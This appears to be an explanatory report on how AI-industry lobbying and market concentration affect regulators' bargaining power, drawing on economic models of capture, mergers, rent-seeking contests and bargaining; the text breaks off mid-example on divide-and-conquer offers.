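# Industry Lobbying and the Bargaining Power of Regulators in Frontier Technology Policy

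## Lobbying, market concentration and what gives a regulator leverage

Lobbying is paid or organised effort to influence public decisions. Businesses accounted for 87 percent of lobbying spending in the United States in 2019, according to *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024). Officials learn from lobbyists how a rule would work and whom it would hurt, but they tend to hear most from those who can afford to lobby.

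Both effects are stronger in frontier technology policy, which sets rules for technologies that are still changing fast, such as the most advanced AI models. A handful of companies know the product far better than the officials who would regulate it, and governments usually want the product as well as protection from its risks. Competition between those companies could change how much they spend on influence and what terms a government can get from them, such as how much testing they do before a release. A change in the market can affect one of these without affecting the other.

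A policymaker, in what follows, is anyone who sets rules, including a legislator. A regulator is an agency that applies rules to firms.

### Channels of influence

The most direct channel of influence is the lobbyist, an employee or consultant who contacts officials for a company. Firms lobby alone or through trade associations, and market structure seems to affect which they choose. Cowgill and colleagues review earlier research that found firms in industries with few sellers lobby alone more often than firms in competitive industries, which tend to rely on associations.

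Campaign money acts earlier than lobbying, by influencing who holds office. A US political action committee (PAC) collects contributions and passes them to candidates within legal limits. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give them to candidates. Campaign Legal Center, a legal group that wants tighter rules on political money, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors put more than $180 million into super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

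Expert advice is harder to see and possibly more important. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future*, which argues against technology-specific laws, that agencies often lack the knowledge to regulate a new technology and so turn to the industry's own experts. Their advice can be accurate but still biased, because the company chooses which results to share. Through the "revolving door", companies also hire former officials who know the agency from the inside, and the hope of such a job may make current officials more lenient.

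Companies also try to influence officials by swaying public opinion through advertising, commissioned studies and open letters. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl, which campaigns against corporate influence, describes a letter called "EU needs AI" that Meta coordinated in September 2024. The letter was presented as the voice of European business, but at least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, took its money or had a close partnership with it.

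### Concentration in numbers

Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms hold most of it. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Ten firms with 10 percent each give 10 × 100 = 1,000. If two of them merge, the sum becomes 400 + 800 = 1,200. Four equal firms give 2,500, but one firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, because squaring gives the largest firm extra weight.

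The index depends on how the market is defined. It also does not measure firms' political positions, so a market split equally between two firms scores 5,000 whether they want the same law or opposite ones.

### Capture and bargaining power

The oldest worry about lobbying is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry rather than the public. In the classic statement of the theory, the economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) explains that early models had agencies protect industries in exchange for political support, while later ones treat lobbying as a trade in resources and information. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture in AI regulation does not require bribery.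 An official who hears mostly from industry could sincerely come to share its views.

Dickinson and LobbyControl both consider regulatory capture a danger, but Dickinson sees it as a reason to pass fewer special laws for new technology, while LobbyControl sees it as a reason to keep companies further from lawmakers.

Most dealings between governments and firms, though, stop short of capture. Bargaining power, or leverage, is a matter of degree. It is the ability to get terms closer to what one wants, and much of it comes from each side's outside option, which is what that side gets if there is no deal.

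In a hypothetical case, a company would earn €100 million from selling a product in a country, or €40 million from using the same staff and machines elsewhere. It will therefore accept conditions that cost it up to €60 million. The government has no other supplier, and would settle for conditions that cost the company only €10 million rather than go without the product. The two sides could therefore agree on conditions that cost the company anywhere from €10 million to €60 million.

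Now a rival offers an equally good product and will accept conditions costing €50 million. The government has no reason to take less than that from either company, so the range narrows to €50–60 million. Then a neighbouring country offers each company €85 million to go there instead. Neither will now accept conditions costing more than €15 million, so the government can no longer get close to €50 million, even with two sellers.

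*Corporations and Regulators* (2013) derives a similar range for the outright purchase of influence. A company makes a transfer *t* in return for an amount of influence Δ, so the price per unit of influence is *p* = *t*/Δ. Both sides gain from a sale only if *C* < *p* < *B*, where *C* is the regulator's cost and *B* is the company's benefit per unit of influence. The model is about collusion, and most bargaining over rules is lawful, but in both cases the bounds exist because neither side accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. The paper also allows for competition among regulators selling influence and among companies buying it.

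### Four claims about competition

How competition affects lobbying probably depends on the type of rule at stake. A shared-interest rule, such as a barrier to new entrants, helps or hurts all firms in an industry alike, while a divisive rule helps some at the expense of others. Given this distinction, the common arguments can be reduced to four claims.

1. **More competition lowers lobbying for shared-interest rules.** Cowgill and colleagues give the main reason, which is that rivalry eats up part of the gain. If a barrier keeps newcomers out but the firms inside go on undercutting each other, customers receive much of the benefit and the firms have less to lobby for. Each can also leave the work to the others, the free riding that an earlier draft by Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021) put at the centre.

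2. **More competition raises lobbying over divisive rules.** The more easily customers switch between two firms, the more each gains from a rule that burdens the other.

3. **Divided firms give policymakers better terms.** A rival that will accept a stricter condition improves the government's outside option. It may also tell officials that the condition is cheaper to meet than the first company made out.

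4. **Exit threats and rivalry between governments worsen those terms.** An exit threat is a firm's threat to withdraw products, investment or headquarters from a jurisdiction. Rivalry can also weaken a government's resolve without any threat from a company. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, expects states to accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their geopolitical rivals are doing the same.

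A single bill can fall under both of the first two claims. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warn that safety standards or limits on computing power could be easier for established AI companies to meet than for newcomers. The established companies share an interest in such a rule, but it divides them from the newcomers, so anyone testing the claims must first specify whose lobbying counts.

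The fourth claim also depends on the company being able to serve only one of the two countries, as in the invented case. Software is different because a company can sell the same model in both countries at little extra cost, and leaving one mostly means losing its revenue. A threat to build a data centre elsewhere is more credible, since the money and chips can go to only one place. A threat to withdraw a model becomes credible when one country's conditions would raise the company's costs everywhere.

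### Why spending does not measure influence

Rearranging the price formula gives *t* = *p* × Δ, so knowing the size of a transfer is not enough to work out how much influence it bought. A transfer of €10 million could buy ten units of influence at €1 million each from a sympathetic official, or two units at €5 million each from a reluctant one.

A company may need only a phone call to get its way if officials believe its threat to leave. A weak company facing a hostile ministry may lobby for years and lose. Opponents' efforts can also cancel out, so that both sides spend heavily and the rule stays the same. And firms spend more when a bill that would hurt them is on the way, so heavy spenders can look ineffective merely because they were already in trouble.

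Some pressure on regulators comes through foreign governments and does not show up in the lobbying spending that companies declare locally. According to LobbyControl, the senior Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would enlist President Trump's help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. In March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google. Press reports say she did so to avert US retaliation. This kind of pressure does not always replace spending, since Meta also declares the largest EU lobbying budget of any company.

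Judging a government's bargaining power therefore requires comparing the terms it first asked for with those it got, and estimating what would have happened without a deal. That estimate is usually guesswork. A company's consent proves little by itself, because the rule may only require what the company was already doing.

### The frontier AI market in late 2026

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI and Anthropic, each valued at close to $1 trillion, as the chief US rivals. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, also build models. Nvidia is the dominant designer of the chips that most developers use to train and run their systems.

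In 2023 Vipra and Korinek expected the market for frontier models to be concentrated and tend towards natural monopoly, with brisk competition behind the frontier. Training a leading model costs a great deal but serving each additional customer costs very little, which favours large companies, and the talent and computing power needed at the frontier are scarce. Three years later several companies still share the frontier, so the market is concentrated but not a monopoly. These companies may be less independent than their number suggests, however, since by 2023 Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic.

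The competition behind the frontier now comes largely from China. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the best of these are some months behind the leading closed models. A government bargaining with a US developer could use them as a substitute. They also pose a problem for any regulator, because no one can recall the copies once the models are released.

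Governments differ in what they can offer AI companies and what they can threaten them with. The United States is home to the leading developers of closed models and to Nvidia, so its federal and state lawmakers can regulate them directly. The European Union relies more on its power to set conditions for access to its large market. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. China regulates its own developers while competing with the United States for the technological lead.

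### What the disclosure records cover

Most statistics on lobbying in the United States come from quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbyist is someone who contacts covered officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. The reports list the issues, the lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and total spending rounded to the nearest $10,000. They do not break down spending by issue, and filers need not state which side they took.

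The gaps for expert advice are large. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, a "lobbying contact" does not include congressional testimony, work on official advisory committees, public comments on a proposed rule, or written answers to an official's request for specific information. Preparation for these still counts as lobbying activity if it also supports a lobbying contact. The executive officials covered are mainly political appointees and other senior figures, so talks with an agency's career technical staff are generally not lobbying contacts.

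Lobbying totals are not strictly comparable between companies because companies can choose how to calculate them. Under the default method, a company leaves out fees for placing advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives, and counts work on state laws only where it also serves federal lobbying. Companies that instead use the tax code's definitions must include state, local and grassroots lobbying.

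The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated that lobbyists had documents to support the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, but that about 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's past government posts. The law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered, or to establish whether the reports cover all lobbying.

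Under a separate system, candidates, PACs and super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. A listed donor may be a nonprofit group that does not name its own donors, and the filings do not show what policy a donor hoped for.

The EU's transparency register is voluntary, and its coverage is nominally wider but less reliable. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the Council and the Commission require registration only for meetings with their most senior people, and that no institution requires it for meetings with staff below the rank of director-general. Emails, unscheduled phone calls and chance encounters do not count as meetings. The main sanction is removal from the register, and only six registrants were removed after a complaint and investigation between 2019 and 2022.

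Companies declare their own lobbying budgets. Among 189 corporate entries of €1 million or more, LobbyControl found at least 16 that looked implausibly high. It also suspects some of the larger lobby groups of declaring too little.

Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, reports a *Financial Times* tally of meetings with EU policymakers since the 2024 European election, based on the register and the Parliament's and Commission's own records. Google had held 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company. The tally measures access and includes only meetings that officials logged.

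The EU may make registration compulsory for anyone who lobbies on behalf of a non-EU government. Member states have agreed a negotiating position on the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). US companies that lobby Brussels themselves, or ask the US government to press Brussels for them, would apparently stay under the voluntary system.

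## Formal models of how competition changes lobbying

Disclosure records can show that an industry spent more on lobbying after a merger, but not why. Formal models offer possible reasons by specifying what firms want and what a policymaker will accept, then deriving how much the firms would spend.

### Free riding and Stigler's conjecture

Suppose a barrier to new entrants would be worth €100 million to an industry of ten equal firms, and the campaign for it would cost €15 million. Together the firms would gain €85 million. But each firm's share of the benefit is only €10 million, so none will pay for the campaign alone, and each would rather leave it to the other nine. With five equal firms, each share rises to €20 million, so any one firm would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign.

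The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), used this reasoning against the common assumption that groups act on their shared interests. He argued that some lobbying is likely if one member's fraction of the group's gain exceeds *C*/*V*, the cost of the campaign divided by its value to the whole group. In the example, *C*/*V* is 0.15, which is between a tenth and a fifth.

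The largest firm's share of the benefit therefore matters more than the number of firms. If one of the ten firms would get 40 percent of the benefit, it would pay €15 million to gain €40 million, and the other nine would share €60 million without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large firm still lobbies less than would be best for the industry as a whole. It stops when another euro of lobbying brings it only one euro of benefit, although that euro would bring the whole industry €2.50.

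Firms would like fewer competitors in the market, but they welcome new members to a lobbying group because those members might share the costs. Olson thought that large groups could hold together only through compulsion or through benefits reserved for members. He therefore saw an association's political strength as a by-product of its other activities.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries often seek barriers to entry and seldom seek cash because newcomers would take a share of the cash. He put the cost of US oil import quotas to consumers at $5 billion a year or more, and reasoned that existing refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if they had not had to share it with every new refiner the subsidy drew in.

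He was more tentative about concentration. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour and could offer only "plausible conjectures", one of which was that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. His own statistics, on truck weight limits and occupational licences, did not test this directly. Later readers have been less cautious than he was about this conjecture. They have also been more critical of the article's boldest claim, that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online economics publication, criticises that claim as overstated.

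### How a merger raises the value of protection

Cowgill and colleagues reach Stigler's conjecture by another route, which does not need free riding at all. In their model two firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce. The price is

*P* = *A* + *R* − *Q*,

where *Q* is the firms' total output, *A* stands for the size of the market and *R* is the protection that the firms get from the policymaker. A tariff or a licensing requirement, for example, makes an outsider's product dearer, so the firms inside can charge more for the same output. Each unit costs 1 to make. The policymaker would choose *R* = 0 if nobody lobbied, and loses *wR*²/2 from any protection, so that small favours cost little and large ones cost a great deal.

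The firms lobby first and compete afterwards. The lobbying is a menu auction, in which each firm offers the policymaker a payment for each possible level of protection and the policymaker then chooses a level. The outcome is the level that maximises the firms' combined profit minus the policymaker's loss.

Take *A* = 2 and *w* = 1. For a given *R*, the two firms together earn 2(1 + *R*)²/9. As protection rises, their profit increases at a rate of 4(1 + *R*)/9 and the policymaker's loss increases at a rate of *R*. The two rates are equal at *R* = 0.8. The firms must compensate the policymaker for the resulting loss of 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Because the firms all want the same thing, they need pay no more than this, and the policymaker ends up no better off than without lobbying. Their combined profit rises from 0.22 to 0.72, so they gain about 0.18 after the payment.

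If the firms merge, the monopoly earns (1 + *R*)²/4. Profit then rises with protection at a rate of (1 + *R*)/2, so the balance is at *R* = 1 and the payment rises to 0.5.

The merger matters because competition reduces the firms' gains from protection. When a barrier goes up, each of two rivals expands its output without considering that this lowers the price the other gets. One unit of protection raises the price by half a unit with a monopoly, a third of a unit with two firms, and a sixth with five, and the rest goes to customers.

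The merger then raises the price customers pay in two ways, as Cowgill and colleagues stressed in the 2022 version of their paper. In the numerical example, the price rises from 1.60 to 2.00. The loss of competition adds 0.30 at the old level of protection, and the additional protection that the monopoly obtains adds the other 0.10.

The same algebra for *n* identical firms gives

*R* = 2*n*(*A* − 1) / (*w*(*n* + 1)² − 2*n*).

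With *A* = 2 and *w* = 1 this reduces to 2*n*/(*n*² + 1). Five firms would get protection of about 0.38 and pay about 0.07 in total, less than a quarter of what two firms pay. These figures are calculated from the model and assume that a merger saves no costs. Cowgill and colleagues add a cost saving when they model more than two firms, because a merger among several firms in this type of market may otherwise be unprofitable for the merging firms.

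Free riding does not affect these figures, because the policymaker weighs all the offers together and so coordinates the firms. If the firms struggled to agree on who should pay, a merger would raise lobbying for that reason as well. Olson connected firms' failure to cooperate in lobbying with their failure to cooperate in setting output, which is the problem in the merger model. He treated a high market price as a collective good, which each firm undermines by selling more.

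Market growth can easily hide the effect of competition. Payments in the model rise with the square of *A* − 1, and five firms would pay as much as the original two if *A* − 1 were a little more than twice as large. Rising expenditure in a young industry that is becoming more competitive is therefore not evidence against the model.

### The cost of starting to lobby

Most US firms spend nothing on lobbying. To account for this, Cowgill and colleagues add an earlier stage in which each firm decides whether to pay the fixed cost of a policy office and staff with the right relationships. Only firms that pay it can lobby.

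In the numerical example, each of two firms earns 0.200 before the cost of its lobbying office if both lobby, and 0.184 if it leaves the lobbying to the other. A second office is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.016. If an office costs between 0.016 and 0.032, one firm lobbies alone and earns 0.143 before paying for its office, while its rival earns 0.184. This free riding reduces protection from 0.8 to 0.29 and payments to the policymaker from 0.32 to 0.04. If an office costs more than 0.032, neither firm lobbies.

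A merged firm would pay up to 0.25 for the same office. With a cost of 0.1, for instance, the merger would raise payments from zero to 0.5. This increase is much larger than in the basic model, and it suggests that the effect of mergers could appear in firms lobbying for the first time as well as in larger budgets.

Two firms can also share an office without merging, by setting up a joint association. If the association cost 0.1, the firms would gain about 0.08 between them after paying both the association and the policymaker. They would need some way to stop either firm from dropping out and still benefiting from the protection.

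### Contests over divisive rules

All of this reasoning assumes the firms want the same rule. If they are fighting over who gets an exclusive government contract or whose product an exemption covers, competition increases lobbying spending.

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, credit him with the insight that a fight over a privilege is itself a loss to society, because the people who work on it could have produced something useful. In a Tullock contest for a prize worth *V*, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and no firm gets its money back, even if it wins. If a firm spends *x* and total spending is *X*, its expected profit is *Vx*/*X* − *x*. The firm raises its spending until another euro adds one euro to its expected winnings.

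Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* gives a formula which implies that each of *n* equal firms spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², for a total of (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. With two firms, each spends 0.25*V*, and the total is 0.5*V*. With five, each spends only 0.16*V*, but the total rises to 0.8*V*, and each firm's expected profit falls from 0.25*V* to 0.04*V*.

| Equal firms | Shared-interest rule: protection | Shared-interest rule: total payment | Divisive rule: total spending |
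| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50*V* |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.67*V* |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.80*V* |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.90*V* |

The two kinds of spending move in opposite directions, but their amounts aren't comparable. The payments for a shared-interest rule are derived from the chosen market size and the policymaker's dislike of protection, while the contest model assumes the value of the prize. These results don't show which kind of lobbying is larger in a real industry.

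Total spending also depends on how strongly money sways the decision. In Corchón's more general version of the contest, each firm's spending is raised to a power ε before it affects the odds. For values of ε up to 1, total spending is ε times what it is in the simpler version. With ε = 0.5, five firms would spend 0.4*V* instead of 0.8*V*, because an extra euro improves a firm's odds by less.

The simple formula assumes that all firms choose their spending at once, but real lobbyists watch one another. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when firms move one after another, a few firms can together spend almost the whole value of the prize, though with only two firms the order makes no difference. Five firms that can observe and answer each other's campaigns might therefore spend more than the 0.8*V* from the simple formula.

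In a 2022 model by Cowgill and colleagues, each of two competing firms can lobby for protection that helps the whole industry or for a private favour, such as a targeted subsidy. A private favour raises demand for that firm's product and hurts its rival. If the two firms merge, lobbying for the shared protection increases, but total lobbying for private favours falls.

Under the model's formulas, a merger can cut the total payment by more than half. With a market size of 1 and a policymaker to whom private favours are fairly costly, two rival firms pay 0.064 in total, and each gets a favour of 0.047. After they merge, the payment is 0.031. If one of the rivals stopped paying, the policymaker would hear only from the other and would turn the first firm's favour of 0.047 into a burden of about 0.057. Each rival pays partly to prevent this, whereas a monopoly pays less because there is no rival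 for the policymaker to favour instead.

But the favour more than doubles, to 0.111 on the one product the monopoly still sells. Spending halves, yet policy moves further from what the policymaker would have chosen without lobbying. This example supports the paper's warning that lower lobbying after a merger need not mean better policy for consumers.

### A leader that no longer needs protection

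In the models described so far, firms lobby once and their technology never changes. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models a relationship between a firm and a policymaker that develops over time. In their model, market power brings political power, which brings more market power, but only up to a point.

The three economists explain the mechanism in a ProMarket article. A policymaker can exclude all firms but one from a market. The favoured firm earns monopoly profits and shares them with her. At first, the excluded firms could compete if she let them in, so her protection is very valuable and she can ask for a large share. The favoured firm invests and improves its product, while its rivals fall behind because they have no customers and therefore little reason to invest.

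With continued protection, the leader could eventually beat its rivals without the policymaker's help. It would then have no reason to keep sharing its profits with her. To avoid this, she would open the market before the lead became too large and let the rivals catch up, so that her protection would be valuable to the leader again.

The firm anticipates this and limits its own investment, keeping its lead small enough that the policymaker continues to protect it. The result is a monopoly that innovates very little. The paper calls this a "Reverse Arrow Effect", after Kenneth Arrow's theory that competition encourages innovation. It is the reverse because in this model innovation would lead to competition, so the firm avoids both.

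Making entry somewhat harder can therefore improve matters, because it weakens the threat that gives the policymaker leverage over the firm. This holds only up to a point, according to the paper, because very high barriers would leave the public with an entrenched monopoly.

The result seems to conflict with the merger model by Cowgill and colleagues, in which a monopoly pays the most for protection. But a merger in that model does not reduce the threat from the outside product that protection guards against, whereas in the model by Callander and colleagues, the leader's own progress makes outsiders less of a threat. A firm might therefore pay the most for protection when it has a large market share but only a small technological lead.

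Frontier AI companies may well be in that position, with open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones. But in the formal model, excluded firms stagnate because they have nowhere else to sell, which fits AI companies badly. A Chinese developer that lost access to the US market would still have customers at home and a strong incentive to improve its models, so a protected American leader could not safely slow down.

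### When the firms are not alike

The basic merger model assumes identical firms, which accounts for much of its simplicity. Size is the easiest difference to add. Olson's argument suggests that the largest firm will carry most of the cost of a shared campaign, but that firm doesn't necessarily get the best terms. Stigler observed that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. In 1959, for example, the smallest US oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

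Cowgill and colleagues also consider an industry of low-cost firms, which grow large, and high-cost firms, which stay small. They conclude that a merger of large firms raises lobbying more than a merger of small firms, because it creates more market power. But if both mergers save the same amount, their algebra seems to imply a slightly larger increase when the small firms merge. With four firms, two with a unit cost of 1 and two with a unit cost of 1.1, and no savings from merging, total payments rise from 0.100 to 0.157 if the large firms merge and to 0.168 if the small ones do. The increase is larger in the second case because fewer inefficient producers remain and there is more output to protect. In their data, mergers of larger firms were associated with larger increases in lobbying, but the reason probably lies outside this part of the model.

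How firms compete matters for lobbying at least as much as how many there are. The formal model uses competition in quantities because that gives the simplest formulas. If two firms with equal costs sold identical products and competed only on price, they would undercut each other until profits vanished, however high the barrier to outsiders, and neither would pay anything for protection. AI models aren't identical, and a developer short of chips can't take on all its rivals' customers, so some profit would remain. Still, a price war between two companies could weaken their interest in a shared barrier more than the arrival of several new competitors who kept prices up.

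Views about safety are harder to include in these models, which all assume that firms care only about profit. A company might support mandatory testing because it fears what a careless rival could release. One could add that concern to the company's payoff without changing the rest of the mathematics, but it would be hard to distinguish from self-interest. A company that already tests its products thoroughly would lose little from a testing rule and would gain from the burden on others, so it could lobby for the same law out of either motive.

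Such a law may also be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's thesis along these lines. Requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective may benefit the public on balance, but the proof costs so much that established companies can cope far better than small innovators. In a model that includes only the barrier to entry, the whole rule would count as a favour to industry.

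When companies disagree over safety, the lobbying contest is also between camps rather than individual companies. Suppose that two companies want a testing rule and two oppose it, and that each side has a total stake of *V*, split equally between its members. Each company can leave the spending to its ally, and Tullock's formula gives total spending of 0.25*V*. If each camp were a single company with the whole stake, the total would be 0.5*V*. Having more companies thus reduces spending in this case, even though the rule is divisive. According to Hillman and Long, Tullock gave the shared nature of many political benefits as one explanation for why real lobbying spending looks so small relative to the sums at stake.

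Differences in business model can also divide the industry. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release would be a small burden for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but close to a ban for one that publishes its weights. A cap on computing power might shield established developers from newcomers, but it would also reduce Nvidia's sales. In the merger model, protection raises every firm's profit by assumption, whereas rules like these would raise some firms' profits and lower others'.

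Companies can also start as allies on a policy and later become opponents. Hillman and Long describe two-stage contests in which firms may first work together to persuade a government to create a privilege and then fight over who gets it. For example, established AI developers might campaign together for a law requiring a licence to train the most powerful AI models, then lobby against one another over the tests a company must pass to obtain one. An additional competitor would tend to reduce spending in the first stage and increase it in the second, and the formal models do not determine which effect would be larger.

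## Formal models of a policymaker's bargaining power

Most models of lobbying are about how much firms will pay and for what. The terms a policymaker can get from firms also depend on other factors, most importantly each side's outside options and how much the firms disagree with one another.

### Outside options and the split of the gain

The mathematician John Nash gave the standard answer for two parties in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as treating identical parties alike, and proved that the only settlement that meets them all is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If the two sides can freely transfer value to each other, each gets the value of its outside option plus half of the joint gain.

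Later versions allow unequal shares. The government then gets

*g* + *β*(*V* − *g* − *f*),

where *V* is the total value of a deal, *g* and *f* are the outside options of the government and the firm, and *β* is the government's share of the joint gain.

The hypothetical company in the earlier example would accept conditions costing it up to €60 million, and the government would settle for €10 million. If each euro of cost to the company is worth a euro to the government, and they split the gains from a deal equally, they agree on €35 million. If a rival would accept €50 million, the government's outside option rises by €40 million, and the agreed cost rises by half of that, to €55 million. If there is no rival, but a neighbouring country raises what the company could earn elsewhere from €40 million to €85 million, the agreed cost falls to €12.5 million.

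Under the simple formula, even a poor alternative helps a little. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton disputed this in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), arguing that a threat to walk away matters only if walking away beats the deal already expected. A rival willing to accept €30 million would then change nothing, since the government can get €35 million anyway, whereas the formula would put the conditions at €45 million. Bargains between their laboratory subjects fitted this view better. If they are right, a company's threat to leave has no effect unless the offer from abroad exceeds the €65 million it would earn by staying and complying.

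The share *β* depends partly on which side loses less by waiting, as Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 with a model in which two sides take turns making offers. A regulator who must approve a product before its sale is in a strong position, because the company loses revenue while they negotiate. Once the product has millions of users, the company can keep selling it during the talks, and the regulator has more reason to settle quickly.

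### Bids from opposing firms

When several firms want something from the same policymaker, the policymaker can often reject one firm's offer and accept another's. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) developed the general theory of menu auctions in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*.

Suppose that adopting a rule would leave the policymaker worse off by 1, perhaps through lost votes. Firm A values the rule at 10, and firm B would pay up to 8 to stop it. A must therefore pay 9 to match B's offer and make up for the policymaker's loss. The policymaker's net gain is 8, and A's is 1.

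Now suppose that B also wants the rule. Nobody bids against it, so A and B together need to pay only 1, and the policymaker gains nothing. The firms in the merger model by Cowgill and colleagues are in this position.

The rule passes in both cases, but the firms' disagreement changes how much the policymaker is paid. B's offer accounts for the policymaker's entire gain, but B pays nothing when it loses, so a record of payments would suggest that only the other firm cared about the rule.

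Bernheim and Whinston conclude more generally that the policymaker's payoff rises with the conflict between the bidders. A stronger preference doesn't necessarily help the firm that holds it. If B's dislike of the rule grew from 8 to 8.5, A would have to pay 9.5, the policymaker would keep the difference, and B would still lose.

Conflict is greatest when two firms want a single privilege worth *V* to either of them. Each will bid up to *V*, so the policymaker receives the full *V*. In a Tullock contest, the same two firms together spend half of *V*, and the money goes to lobbyists. Real influence probably combines the two models, since a company pays its lobbyists whatever the outcome but can make its support for a politician depend on it.

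The policymaker's gain also depends on whether firms can bid for parts of a decision or only for the whole. In an example adapted from Bernheim and Whinston, a ministry has two contracts to award. Firm A values the first at 6, the second at 5 and the pair at 8, while firm B's values are 5, 6 and 7. If both firms bid only for the pair, A wins it for 7. If they also bid for each contract separately, A takes the first, B takes the second, and the ministry gets only 3. Bernheim and Whinston consider the second outcome more plausible, especially if the bidders can talk to each other. The firms put the contracts to better use when they split them, but a policymaker might do better by insisting on one indivisible rule than by letting each firm obtain the exemptions it wants most.

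*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) applied the menu auction to tariffs. In the model, politicians care about both campaign contributions and voters' welfare, and industries bid for protection. One result is that lobby groups may prefer tariffs to more efficient ways of transferring income. When transfers are efficient, politicians lose less by favouring one group over another, so the groups have to bid harder against each other and the politicians keep more of the gain.

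In an empirical paper also called *Protection for Sale*, Goldberg and Maggi (1999) found that the pattern of US trade protection in 1983 fitted the model's basic predictions, and estimated that the government gave voters' welfare far more weight than contributions. The fit supports the idea of an auction only indirectly, however, because nobody observed the offers. Donors may instead have used contributions to gain access to politicians and then persuaded them with arguments.

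### When officeholders keep the gain

An official can have great leverage over companies and use none of it for the public. In the first example, the policymaker could take the 8 as campaign money, a future job or help with another bill, and the public would get the same rule as if A and B had agreed. The public shares in the gain only if the policymaker takes it in a form that benefits the public, for instance by requiring A to accept independent testing in exchange for the rule.

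Officials may even profit from conflict they create themselves. The law professor Fred McChesney pointed out in *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987) that private groups organise to avoid losses from government as well as to obtain favours. A politician can therefore threaten a harmful measure and accept payment for dropping it. According to a review of his later book from the Independent Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, McChesney's examples include threats to cut prices in a regulated industry and to withdraw a licence to operate.

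The Independent Institute also treats the regulation of used-car dealers as a case of extortion, with politicians as the winners. In 1975 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to start work on a rule about dealers' warranties. The commission issued it in 1982, with costly requirements to disclose defects. Dealers spent millions lobbying Congress, which vetoed the rule later that year.

The same events also fit a simpler explanation, in which an agency tried to protect car buyers and an industry lobbied successfully against it. Seven years is a long time to wait for a payoff, and many of the legislators who started the process had left office by then. The dealers also did not avoid regulation permanently, since the commission adopted a weaker rule in 1984.

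A threat of this kind also has to be believable. If passing a bill would cost a firm 10 and the bill's sponsor 1, the firm can refuse to pay and expect the sponsor to drop the bill anyway. The sponsor is in a much stronger position if a rival firm or an angry public wants the bill to pass. Officials can therefore extract more from a divided industry, even when they have no interest in the policy. A company that expects repeated threats has reason to invest less in assets it can't move.

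Interest groups can threaten officials in turn. Pedro Dal Bó and colleagues (2002) modelled groups that can both bribe officials and punish them, for example through prosecution. In their model, corruption becomes more frequent when punishment costs the group less, and able people are deterred from public life. In Nash's terms, the threat worsens the official's outside option, so the group can offer a smaller bribe. A well-funded campaign group could have a similar effect if legislators believe it will finance their opponents, and it might not need to spend the money.

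### Divide-and-conquer offers

A policymaker can sometimes get good terms even when all the firms are on the same side. Suppose a government wants three firms to sign a safety agreement that would cost each of them 5. It can penalize only one firm, which would cost that firm 12, and it will pick the target at random from those that refuse. If all three refuse, each expects to lose 12/3 = 4, so each prefers to refuse.

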